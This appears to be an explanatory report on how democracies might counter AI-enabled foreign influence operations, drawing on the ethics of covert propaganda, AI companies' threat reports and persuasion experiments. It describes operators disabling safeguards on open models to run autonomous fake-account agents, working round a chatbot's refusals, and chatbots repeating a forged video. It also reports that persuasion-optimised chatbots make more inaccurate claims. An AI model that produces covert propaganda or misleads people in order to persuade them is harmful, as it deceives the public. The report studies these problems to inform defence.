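# Can democracies counter AI-enabled influence operations without copying them?

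## What counts as countering influence, and what counts as copying it?

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state, or by people working on its behalf, to change what a foreign public believes or does. Governments have used radio stations, leaflets, forged letters and planted newspaper stories, and over roughly the past fifteen years they have moved much of this work to social media. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, has made the material cheaper and quicker to produce. Authoritarian states use it to sway people in democracies and in countries that belong to neither camp. People who run or advise democratic governments disagree about how to respond. Some would reply in kind, some would stick to defence, and some would take the initiative with true material that openly carries the government's name.

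Much of that disagreement comes down to what "in kind" means. Copying means answering an influence operation with hidden sponsors, fake people or false content. Trying to influence people isn't enough. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) starts from a fast-food billboard and a polio vaccination drive, and nobody thinks a health ministry behaves like an autocracy when it promotes a vaccine. A government can use any one of the three tactics without the others, so it helps to examine a message's sponsor, apparent speaker and content separately before judging it.

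### Four questions about a message

An influence campaign can be described by four things that vary independently: who is speaking, whether the content is true, whether its spread is genuine or staged, and who the audience is. For example, an honest speaker can be wrong, a liar can pass on a true document, and fake accounts can make an accurate news story seem more widely discussed than it is.

That last possibility is easy to miss when thinking only of "disinformation", false or misleading content that someone spreads knowingly. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) argue for checking content, actors and the coordination between them separately, then checking whether anyone has disclosed what is going on. Parody and open partisan campaigning also distort things, but the audience knows what it is looking at. Social media companies already work roughly this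 way. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts (François, 2019, *Actors, Behaviors, Content*). The company stressed that it had acted on their behaviour, not on what they posted.

A message can be attributed, weakly attributed or covert, depending on how openly it discloses its sponsor. An attributed message openly names its real sponsor. A weakly attributed message names its sponsor only where few readers will look, such as at the bottom of an "about" page. A covert message hides or disguises its sponsor.

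Cold War officials classified information by colour. In 1954 the Operations Coordinating Board's *Principles to Assure Coordination of Gray Activities* set out the US government's version. White information was true, and either the government acknowledged it or it came from a source close enough to the government to be taken as the official view. Grey information concealed the government's role and seemed to come from a private American, a friendly local source or no particular source. The Board said audiences would accept it more readily that way. Black information appeared to come from a hostile source, usually to embarrass that source, and could be partly or wholly invented.

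The scheme combines two separate questions, whether a government signs a message and whether the message is true. White propaganda must be both signed and true, so there is no category for a lie that a government tells under its own name. Allies also disagreed about what counted as black. In a British brief from June 1960, published in Cormac's *Techniques of Covert Propaganda*, the test was whether anyone could trace the operation. A secret radio station on British soil could at best be "disavowable", meaning that ministers could deny it with some embarrassment, whereas a black operation had to leave no evidence of Western inspiration. Under the same brief, black pamphlets and letters had to expose some fact that the communists wished to hide, so a forgery could be partly true.

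The CIA did something similar in East Germany in the 1960s. In an operation known as LC-Cassock, it printed near-perfect copies of existing magazines, including their socialist propaganda, and slipped in accurate reports that the authorities would have suppressed (Skerker 2023, *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations*). Readers who believed those reports were right about the facts but wrong about who had written them, which matters because people use a speaker's identity to decide how far to trust a claim. A reader who knows that a gun lobbyist wrote a piece about gun control, for example, might check it elsewhere (Cibralic 2023, *Influence, War, and Ethics*). If the author is openly anonymous, readers at least know that this information is missing, but an invented author hides that from them.

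### A ladder of responses, and one invented case

Suppose a video shows a democracy's frigate dumping drums of waste into the sea off a neutral country's port. A rival state's contractor generated the footage with AI, posted it from an account in the name of a local fisherman, and shared it within the hour from three hundred other accounts it controlled. The speaker is fake, the content is false and the spread is staged. The audience is the town around the port, whose government will soon decide whether the democracy's ships may dock there.

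Something close to this happened on 11 September 2014. According to François, a set of Twitter accounts spread false reports of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, supported by videos and a dedicated website. Officials soon recognised the hoax. The coordination between the accounts became clear later, and the platforms and the US government took some years more to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, had run them. A government under attack may have to choose its response when it knows the content is false but not who is behind it.

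Its mildest option is to **detect**. Analysts establish that the frigate was elsewhere that day and that the three hundred accounts move together. AI can do much of the monitoring. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025) describes a proposed alert system for NATO that would scan text, images and video across platforms and trace campaigns to their origin. Such a system has to process data about ordinary users to tell them from hostile ones, and it will sometimes wrongly flag a real fisherman who shared the video in anger. AI also helps the attacker evade detectors, which look for accounts that don't behave like people. AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of tasks with little supervision) can give each of the three hundred accounts its own habits and vocabulary.

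The democracy may then **expose** the operation by publishing the signs of forgery, the links between the accounts and, if the evidence is good enough, the name of the rival. AI tools help to map these links. But foreign operators can use language models to write fluent local slang, so the clumsy phrasing that used to reveal them is less likely to appear.

To **disrupt** is to take away the means of spreading the video. The democracy can ask the platform to close the accounts, or it can attack the contractor's servers, as US Cyber Command reportedly did when it knocked the Internet Research Agency offline around the 2018 midterm elections. AI makes removal faster, but AI agents also make it faster to open replacement accounts. The most invasive idea in this field, according to Lahmann and colleagues, is a proposal for armed forces to run AI-supported systems that could, as a last resort,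 label or take down messages and ban their authors.

The next option is to **rebut** the video under the government's own name, a form of counter-messaging. The navy publishes the ship's track, and the ambassador invites the port authority to test the water. AI can draft the reply in every local language within minutes, and researchers have designed systems that write and distribute factual corrections automatically, but the attacker can answer with a dozen new versions of the video. Using AI is not in itself copying, since even a synthetic video can be part of a rebuttal. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, suggest that a democracy might release clearly labelled deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people or events, to show the public how easily anyone can make one.

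The next step up is **truthful but weakly attributed content**. The defence ministry pays for a regional shipping news site that publishes accurate articles about who really dumps waste in those waters, but the ministry's name appears only on a page that almost nobody opens. The Pentagon has run broadly similar news sites. With AI, a handful of staff can produce enough articles to fill such a site, and a hostile state can do the same for a hundred sites.

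The democracy could also use **fake personas**. A contractor working for it invents a harbour pilot, gives him an AI-generated face and a posting history, and has him share the frigate's real track. Every fact he posts is true, but he and the forty neighbours who agree with him don't exist. AI agents let both sides run thousands of such personas, each able to hold a conversation.

At the top of the ladder, the democracy **spreads falsehoods** of its own. For example, it might use the same tools that produced the original video to make a cloned recording in which the rival's admiral admits that his own fleet did the dumping.

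The higher rungs are more deceptive, but not necessarily more harmful. Closing the accounts of real, angry fishermen could do more damage to the town than running a dull, accurate shipping site with an "about" page that is evasive about who runs it. The strongest worries about citizens' rights concern detection and disruption, which are near the bottom.

### Where copying begins

Yadav and colleagues set the strictest standard. They judge an operation by the openness of its origins, the quality of its content and what it asks people to do, and it must pass on all three. True information fails if its origin is obscured, and false information fails even if its source is honestly identified. They judge openness by how clear the origin is to the audience, so the shipping site would probably do badly.

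Brandt (2021) argues in *How Democracies Can Win an Information Contest Without Undercutting Their Values* that democracies go wrong when they covertly sway public debate with false or misleading information or with deceptive practices such as fictitious online personas. She gives the example of people linked to France's military who, Facebook revealed in late 2020, had used fake accounts to pose as locals in several African countries, where they argued with Russian fake accounts doing the same. A Facebook official said the two efforts "end up looking sort of the same". In Brandt's view, France should instead have exposed the Russian campaign and worked with the African governments concerned. She would clearly rule out the harbour pilot. The shipping site is harder to classify, because she also lists misrepresenting where content comes from among Russian and Chinese practices.

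Cibralic is more willing to accept disguised speakers than false claims. In one of the article's cases, US officials hide their identities to give Latin American media accurate information about Chinese activities, because the region has good historical reasons to distrust information from Washington. Cibralic calls this arguably justified and treats a disguised speaker as a concern mainly when the disguise undermines the listener's capacity to decide. The harbour pilot would probably fail that test even if his facts were true, since the townspeople believe him because they think he was there.

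Skerker, a military ethicist at the US Naval Academy, argues that whether deception is wrong depends mostly on who is being deceived. People can lose or give up their claim to honest dealing, as intelligence officers do by joining a trade in which everyone tries to trick everyone else. Skerker calls such targets "liable" to deception. Britain therefore did no wrong in 1943 when it planted false invasion plans on a corpse for German intelligence to find. Ordinary civilians are not liable, and deceiving them is presumptively wrong for a liberal state, even in a good cause. Skerker makes a tentative exception for LC-Cassock because the CIA was using deception to undo a deception that the East German state had imposed. That excuse doesn't apply in the neutral port if it has a free press.

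Byman and colleagues want democracies to mostly avoid deepfakes, but they would allow a narrow exception. They imagine a fake video of a Russian general voicing disloyalty, meant for Vladimir Putin alone, on the eve of an invasion. Officials from several departments and someone from outside government who could speak for the public at home would first have to review any such plan. *Cyber Intelligence and Influence*, an essay on preventing atrocities, likewise defends planting false information in an enemy's intelligence.

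Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Fooling a general staff is different from trying to sway a public, so one can accept the corpse and the fake general and still reject every fake persona in the port. The real dispute is over whether a disguised speaker may spread true content to ordinary people. Cibralic would sometimes allow this, but Brandt and Yadav and colleagues would not. The case is not marginal, since according to Tech Policy Press' *Pentagon Psyop Scandal Demands an Urgent Debate on Propaganda Ethics*, many of the fake accounts in a pro-American network that researchers exposed repeated the truthful messages of openly American outlets.

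### Three reasons for restraint

Asymmetric restraint means refusing to use a method that an opponent continues to use. A democracy might refuse because the law forbids the method, because the method is wrong, or because it would do the democracy more harm than good.

International law offers the least help in drawing this line. Lawyers generally reserve the term "armed attack" for operations that cause physical destruction, and Cibralic argues that the harm of influence operations isn't captured by violations of sovereignty or self-determination either. Byman and colleagues think the law is so undeveloped that an eager official could read it as permitting such operations. A government that wants a firm legal limit will mostly have to find it in its own statutes.

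The moral reason not to deceive people holds even if nobody finds out. Skerker argues that deceived people feel they are reasoning normally while serving someone else's ends and, unlike robbery victims, don't know that anything has happened. Brandt relies more on self-interest, arguing that citizens who learn that their government lies abroad may stop believing it at home, and that a contest in deception suits autocracies better. That argument depends on how often operations are exposed and what happens when they are, so evidence could overturn it but not the moral one.

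### Open and censored societies

Such a contest would suit autocracies because open societies are more exposed to outside influence. An open society has few gatekeepers, so outsiders can easily join its debates and deny having done so. A government that tries to shut them out soon comes into conflict with its own citizens' right to speak and read. A government that censors can filter what arrives from abroad and flood the remaining discussion with its own messages. The Chinese government, for example, has paid commentators to post as ordinary citizens and change the subject when criticism builds up. Brandt adds that autocracies face almost no normative limits on official lying and don't care about commercial damage to Western platforms. She expects openness to be the stronger position in the long run, because Russia and China are fragile when information moves freely, but she grants that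 they have the advantage in the short run.

The difference also changes what each rung of the ladder can achieve. In a port with a free press, the navy's signed rebuttal can reach the same people who saw the forged video, but the rival's own citizens may see the video on state television and never see the reply. Warsaw Pact governments jammed the Voice of America, which the US government ran openly, and Skerker thinks this jamming explains why so many operators wanted to hide where their messages came from.

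## What have authoritarian states done with AI, and with what effect?

Suppose the forged video of the frigate spread as its makers hoped. They could measure their success in five ways. Output is how many videos and posts they made. Reach is how many people had one on their screens, and engagement is how many of those people liked, shared or answered it. Belief is whether anyone in the port thought worse of the navy afterwards. Behaviour is what people then did, above all whether the port's government turned the ships away. A campaign can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Most of the figures from 2025 and 2026 measure output, reach and engagement, but the harm democracies fear is a change in belief and behaviour.

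AI companies supply much of the new evidence, because they can read what operators type into their chatbots. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used its chatbot, Claude, until the company shut them down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic uses the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far such operations spread. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories mean more platforms and wider public exposure.

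| Who ran it | Main target | What the operators made with Claude | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking coordinator in Bangui | Central African Republic | Daily radio and news material, staff contracts, forged government papers | Four |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, global viewers | Articles, screen captions, voiceover scripts | None given |
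| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies | Iranians and foreign publics | Doctrine manuals, personas, target lists, content in six languages | Three |
| An operator directed by the United Arab Emirates | Muslim Brotherhood, Sudan war, UN bodies | Material for about 300 fake accounts, reports by a cloned charity, UN testimony | Three |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | US, Brazil, France, DR Congo | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
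| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology firm | Malaysia | A control system for about 1,000 fake accounts, false dossiers | Two |
| Media staff of an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Impersonation of a real activist, synthetic presenters | Two |
| One person in Bangladesh backing an ousted party | Rural Bangladeshis | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
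| One operator in Kenya | Kenyans | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |

Only the Russian, Iranian and Emirati operations can be traced to authoritarian governments. The others show how few resources an operator now needs. The person in Bangladesh had a script and 29 Claude accounts, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A state that wants to hide its role could hire a firm like LKM, whose customers Anthropic couldn't identify.

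The table includes only the cases Anthropic picked as its most notable and novel. Once an operation's content leaves Claude, Anthropic can't observe the operation directly and relies on public sources and other companies' data. None of the nine cases is Chinese, so the evidence on China has to come from elsewhere.

### What the operators use AI for

Much of the work done with AI is clerical. A coordinator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017. Anthropic tied the coordinator to Politology, a propaganda network that Russia's foreign intelligence service probably took over in late 2023. The coordinator had Claude draft pro-Russian and anti-French stories, but also had it draft contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score the staff's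 articles, and recommend whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the coordinator kept the weighting under a neutral label. The coordinator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the coordinator switched to anonymous sources.

Much of OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, also describes office work. The Russian operators it covers worked across Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, which is how OpenAI learned what they were doing. They secretly controlled a "Social Research Center", which Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian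 influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes as a supposed research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote much of its published material themselves. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. Two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company had banned other Russian accounts for promoting a self-described "expert community" in Israel.

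AI also helps operators write convincingly in a second language. OpenAI's October report also covers an Iranian campaign in which operators posed as seven invented journalists and pitched long articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran, to small and midsize outlets. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such authentic-sounding prose a few years ago. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial contractor but couldn't identify who was behind it, so the link to the Iranian government is a guess.

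The evidence on China is mixed. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images claiming that new data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that operators posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to support an influencer who criticised the US. Many real Americans make similar complaints about data centres and electricity bills, so the accounts were deceptive more about who was speaking than about what they claimed. OpenAI has a stake in that debate because it needs the data centres.

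GoLaxy, a Chinese company, has made much bigger claims for its technology. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive at Vanderbilt University, Goldstein and Benson describe a firm that harvests data, builds precise profiles of people and aims AI-driven propaganda at them. The archive holds 399 pages of leaked internal papers, which the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab has also analysed, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy publicly offers to collect data and analyse public sentiment. According to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, the company claims in the leaked papers that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government.

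A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and The Record puts the firm's staff at nearly 1,000. According to Defense One (2025), the Vanderbilt researchers believe GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan and has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The papers are good evidence of what GoLaxy set out to build but weak evidence of what it achieved, because a company selling propaganda has reason to exaggerate. For example, the Istanbul firm in Anthropic's table marketed its platform as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but Anthropic found no sign that its content had reached any authentic community.

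Some operators have gone further and used AI agents to run whole campaigns. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models and, in most cases, switched off the safeguards. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with very little human involvement. The campaigns were crude, and the report relies largely on unnamed US officials. If it is accurate, operators can now run a large network with few staff.

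### Iran's open campaign

During the 2026 war, Iranian officials competed openly for attention, partly by using AI. When President Trump threatened to destroy Iranian civilisation, an Iranian embassy replied on X that 8 p.m. wasn't convenient and asked for another time. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the reply was "We've lost the keys." Officials also posted memes and videos that were often plainly AI-generated. Brandt, in *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back*, counts roughly 900 million views, 22 million likes and 76 million shares for official Iranian accounts on X in the first fifty days of the conflict. That was more than thirty times the engagement of the previous fifty days.

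Alongside the officials, a channel called Explosive Media published Lego-style AI videos. In one, a plastic Trump holds a sign reading "VICTORY!" while his trousers burn. These videos drew millions of views and tens of thousands of likes, so the 900 million came from the officials rather than this channel.

This is a hard case because most of it breaks none of the rules that separate persuasion from deception. Embassies post the jokes under their own names, the jokes usually contain no factual claim that anyone could correct, and nobody mistakes a toy president for the real one. Brandt calls the approach "not fundamentally deceptive". A democracy that replied with its own signed jokes wouldn't be copying in the sense used here. Explosive Media is a less clear case because it first presented itself as independent, and a representative only later described the Iranian regime as "a customer".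 People who shared the early videos may have thought amateurs made them. It isn't clear what the regime paid for, or whether it had a say in the scripts.

The totals also need careful interpretation. A view on X means a post appeared on a screen, and one user can account for dozens of views. People look up a country's official accounts when it is at war, whether or not the accounts are funny, so nobody can say how much of the thirtyfold rise came from the humour, let alone from AI. Shares also outnumber likes by more than three to one, which is odd because people on X usually like far more posts than they share. Automated accounts or a quirk in the counting might explain this.

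Iran's covert operators were active in the same months. Anthropic found one of them attributing false claims to Western research institutions, including the RAND Corporation and Brookings. Another group, based at a seminary in Mashhad, used dozens of activists to rewrite the security services' public reports under invented identities and paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Much of the spread that Anthropic could see was on an Iranian messaging app, among Persian speakers inside the country. Based on the available numbers, the openly attributed jokes spread much more widely abroad than the covert propaganda.

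### A fake video and the chatbots that repeated it

Storm-1516 is researchers' name for a Russian group that stages false whistleblower videos and conceals its involvement. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, which had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle.

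The next morning, Google's Gemini, its AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors falsehoods online. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the matter. The chatbots had few other sources to draw on. Often nobody has published a rebuttal in the first hours after a new claim appears, a gap researchers call a "data void". Search engines have had the same problem for years. It's unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to plant its story in the chatbots.

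Brandt, who also wrote this article, argues that a chatbot gives a false claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". That seems right, since people who ask a chatbot a question usually want to know whether something is true. But NewsGuard tested the chatbots by asking them about the accusation itself, so the test shows what a voter who asked would have read that morning and doesn't measure how many did. The only measure of audience is the 850,000 views on X.

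### How far the evidence reaches

The effect of AI on output is the easiest to show. In *Generative propaganda*, a peer-reviewed paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after its operators started using AI writing tools. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output doubled once the operators had AI. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles persuaded people about as well as the older ones.

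The operators therefore got twice as many articles at no visible cost in quality. It's a single site, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that they also gained money or staff at around the same time. More important, the people in the survey read the articles because researchers put them in front of them. The experiment measures what an article does to someone who reads it, and leaves open whether anyone would have come across it on their own. (Controlled experiments on how well AI persuades are the subject of the next section.)

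Much AI propaganda seems to attract few readers. LKM's 70 sites published in about 20 languages, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, as did most of the content in its nine cases. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise describes AI-enabled campaigns that mass-produce repetitive, low-quality posts and get minimal engagement. The Iranian contractor who succeeded with fake journalists also mass-produced social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

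The operations that did find an audience mostly relied on one that someone else had built. The Bangui operation got the highest rating in Anthropic's table because it had an FM transmitter, and Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media carried the content. Similarly, NPR reports that OpenAI found that campaigns that placed false stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. AI has made content easier to produce without giving operators an audience. The chatbots that repeated the Talarico story may be an exception, since they reach an enormous audience and outsiders can sometimes get material into their answers for free.

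Researchers have recently measured how propaganda changes what people talk about, an effect that falls between engagement and belief. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed Patrick Warren and Linvill, who run Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, about their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study followed eleven stories that Storm-1516 had invented about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his supposed luxury purchases. Each story contained a telltale word. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together until the group claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the brand's jewellery. The researchers calculated what share of the messages on X that mentioned Zelenskyy also contained the telltale word. That share was close to zero before a story appeared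 and averaged about 8 percent in the week afterwards.

Eight percent is a lot for a handful of invented stories, and the near-zero baseline makes it hard to dismiss. But the figure can include people who rejected the Cartier story as well as people who believed it, because a post calling the story a lie also uses the word "Cartier". The researchers also chose well-documented stories, and a story that failed to spread is less likely to be well documented. Linvill doesn't claim that the stories changed minds. He thinks the group is trying to change what people talk about, partly because politicians may mistake that for what people believe.

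There is no measurement of what audiences believed before and after any of the real campaigns described here. The DCWeekly survey comes closest, but its respondents weren't the site's own audience. Working out whether the Talarico video lost him votes would require comparing Texans who saw it with otherwise similar Texans who didn't, in the final weeks of a race full of other news. But X's software chose who saw the video, and presumably favoured people likely to be interested in it.

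There is some evidence that influence operations affected behaviour, but only for a few individuals. The Russian operators in Latin America claimed in their reports to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school held such an event. When a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

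A fake email to some schools outranks a daily radio programme on the Breakout Scale. The scale ranks an operation higher if it draws in a public figure, which is reasonable to track, but it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. The politician may well have disliked Bandera's admirers already. The hoax fooled a school and gave journalists and a politician something to react to, but it didn't persuade any wider public.

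Operators' own claims of success deserve even less trust. OpenAI found the same Russians taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. The Istanbul firm's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one Malaysian official, on a platform where users could order fake views by the million. People who have to justify a budget to a superior or a client tend to report that the campaign worked, and investigators who rely on leaked reports can easily repeat the exaggeration.

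### A growing threat with an unproven effect

People who see a growing threat can cite several reports. Meduza (2026) reports that the group Storm-1516 was producing fake stories in early 2026 at twice the rate of a year before, and that the US vice president, JD Vance, repeated one of them. Ukrainian intelligence says that a unit of Russian military intelligence pays for the group's servers and AI tools. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) cites an estimate that, before Armenia's 2026 parliamentary election, the group's campaigns were more extensive there than in any other country. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, as saying that AI tools can help foreign operators plan their campaigns and choose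 their audiences, which he calls "a significant evolution in the threat".

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. The evidence supports this view. There is documented growth in how much content operators can make, how well it reads, and how many people can afford to make it, but nobody has shown comparable growth in how many people change their minds because of it.

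These campaigns may still do harm even though their effects are unproven, because researchers mostly haven't been able to measure whether they change beliefs. A false accusation that moved a few thousand voters could decide a close election without showing up in counts of views and likes. If Linvill is right about what Storm-1516 wants, opinion polls would miss its success too, since a politician who sees a story everywhere and concludes that voters care about it has been influenced even if hardly any of those voters believe it.

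## Does AI persuade as well with truth as with falsehood?

Researchers can measure persuasion more easily in controlled experiments than in real campaigns. They ask people for an opinion, assign some of them at random to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask again. The results help show how much persuasive power a democracy gives up by refusing to lie. It gives up a lot if false claims persuade much better than true ones, but little if true claims work just as well, at least when the facts are on its side.

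In most of these experiments, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. This should reassure a government that wants to stay honest, but it also suggests that people can't be relied on to see through lies.

### More claims, more persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. It gathered nearly 77,000 sets of responses from adults in the UK, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points means the people who talked to the chatbot ended up ten points closer to its side than the control group did.

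Bigger models persuaded only slightly better, with ten times the computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Training after the initial stage could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade best, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. That result complicates any plan to keep persuasive AI away from hostile states.

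Giving the chatbots personal data of the kind GoLaxy harvests about the people they were talking to made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Telling the chatbot to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best. That instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

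The more persuasive the AI was, the less accurate its claims tended to be. Across all the conversations, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. But only 62 percent of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

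The falsehoods look more like a by-product of producing many claims than the cause of the persuasion. David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that needs a million facts will "run out of good ones" and turn to worse ones. The team also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. That test is limited, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions. When the total number of claims was the same, conditions with more inaccurate claims did not tend to be more persuasive.

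Newer models show a similar pattern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and elite debaters, including four world champions, persuaded people in conversations about British policy. AI shifted people's views by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8, relative to people who chatted about something non-political. AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were hardly more likely to suspect lying when a larger share of the claims was false.

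That analysis can't prove that true and false claims work equally well, because nobody assigned them at random. If volume is what counts, though, a speaker who sticks to the truth has one definite disadvantage, because they can run out of material, and will do so sooner on a subject with little evidence.

### Chatbots before real elections

In December 2025, *Nature* published a study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in which chatbots argued for candidates in national elections. In the American part, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that favoured either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that after three rounds of messages, support for the chatbot's candidate had risen by around 2 to 3 points out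 of 100. About a third of that increase remained a month later.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Science News reports that in these experiments, a chatbot arguing for the candidate a person liked less moved that person about 10 points. Americans were probably harder to persuade because most already had firm views on Trump, and the chatbots rarely changed how they planned to vote.

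These chatbots were instructed to stick to facts, and most of what they said was accurate. But in all three countries, the ones arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the ones arguing for left-leaning candidates. A ministry that has AI write its truthful replies would still need to check them, because AI can make errors even when instructed to be accurate, and those errors may be more common on one side of an argument.

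### Debunking conspiracy theories and promoting them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI can persuade with the truth. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons, and GPT-4 Turbo answered those reasons with evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated as true 99.2 percent of the model's claims that they checked.

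In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, issued a warning about the data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their exclusion rules for participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The finding looks sound. The researchers' corrected data, released in September 2026 and covering 2,044 believers, still show a reduction of about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

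Later experiments tested why the method works. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited 2,193 Americans and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. ScienceUpFirst describes another experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which debunking worked whether participants thought they were talking to a person or an AI.

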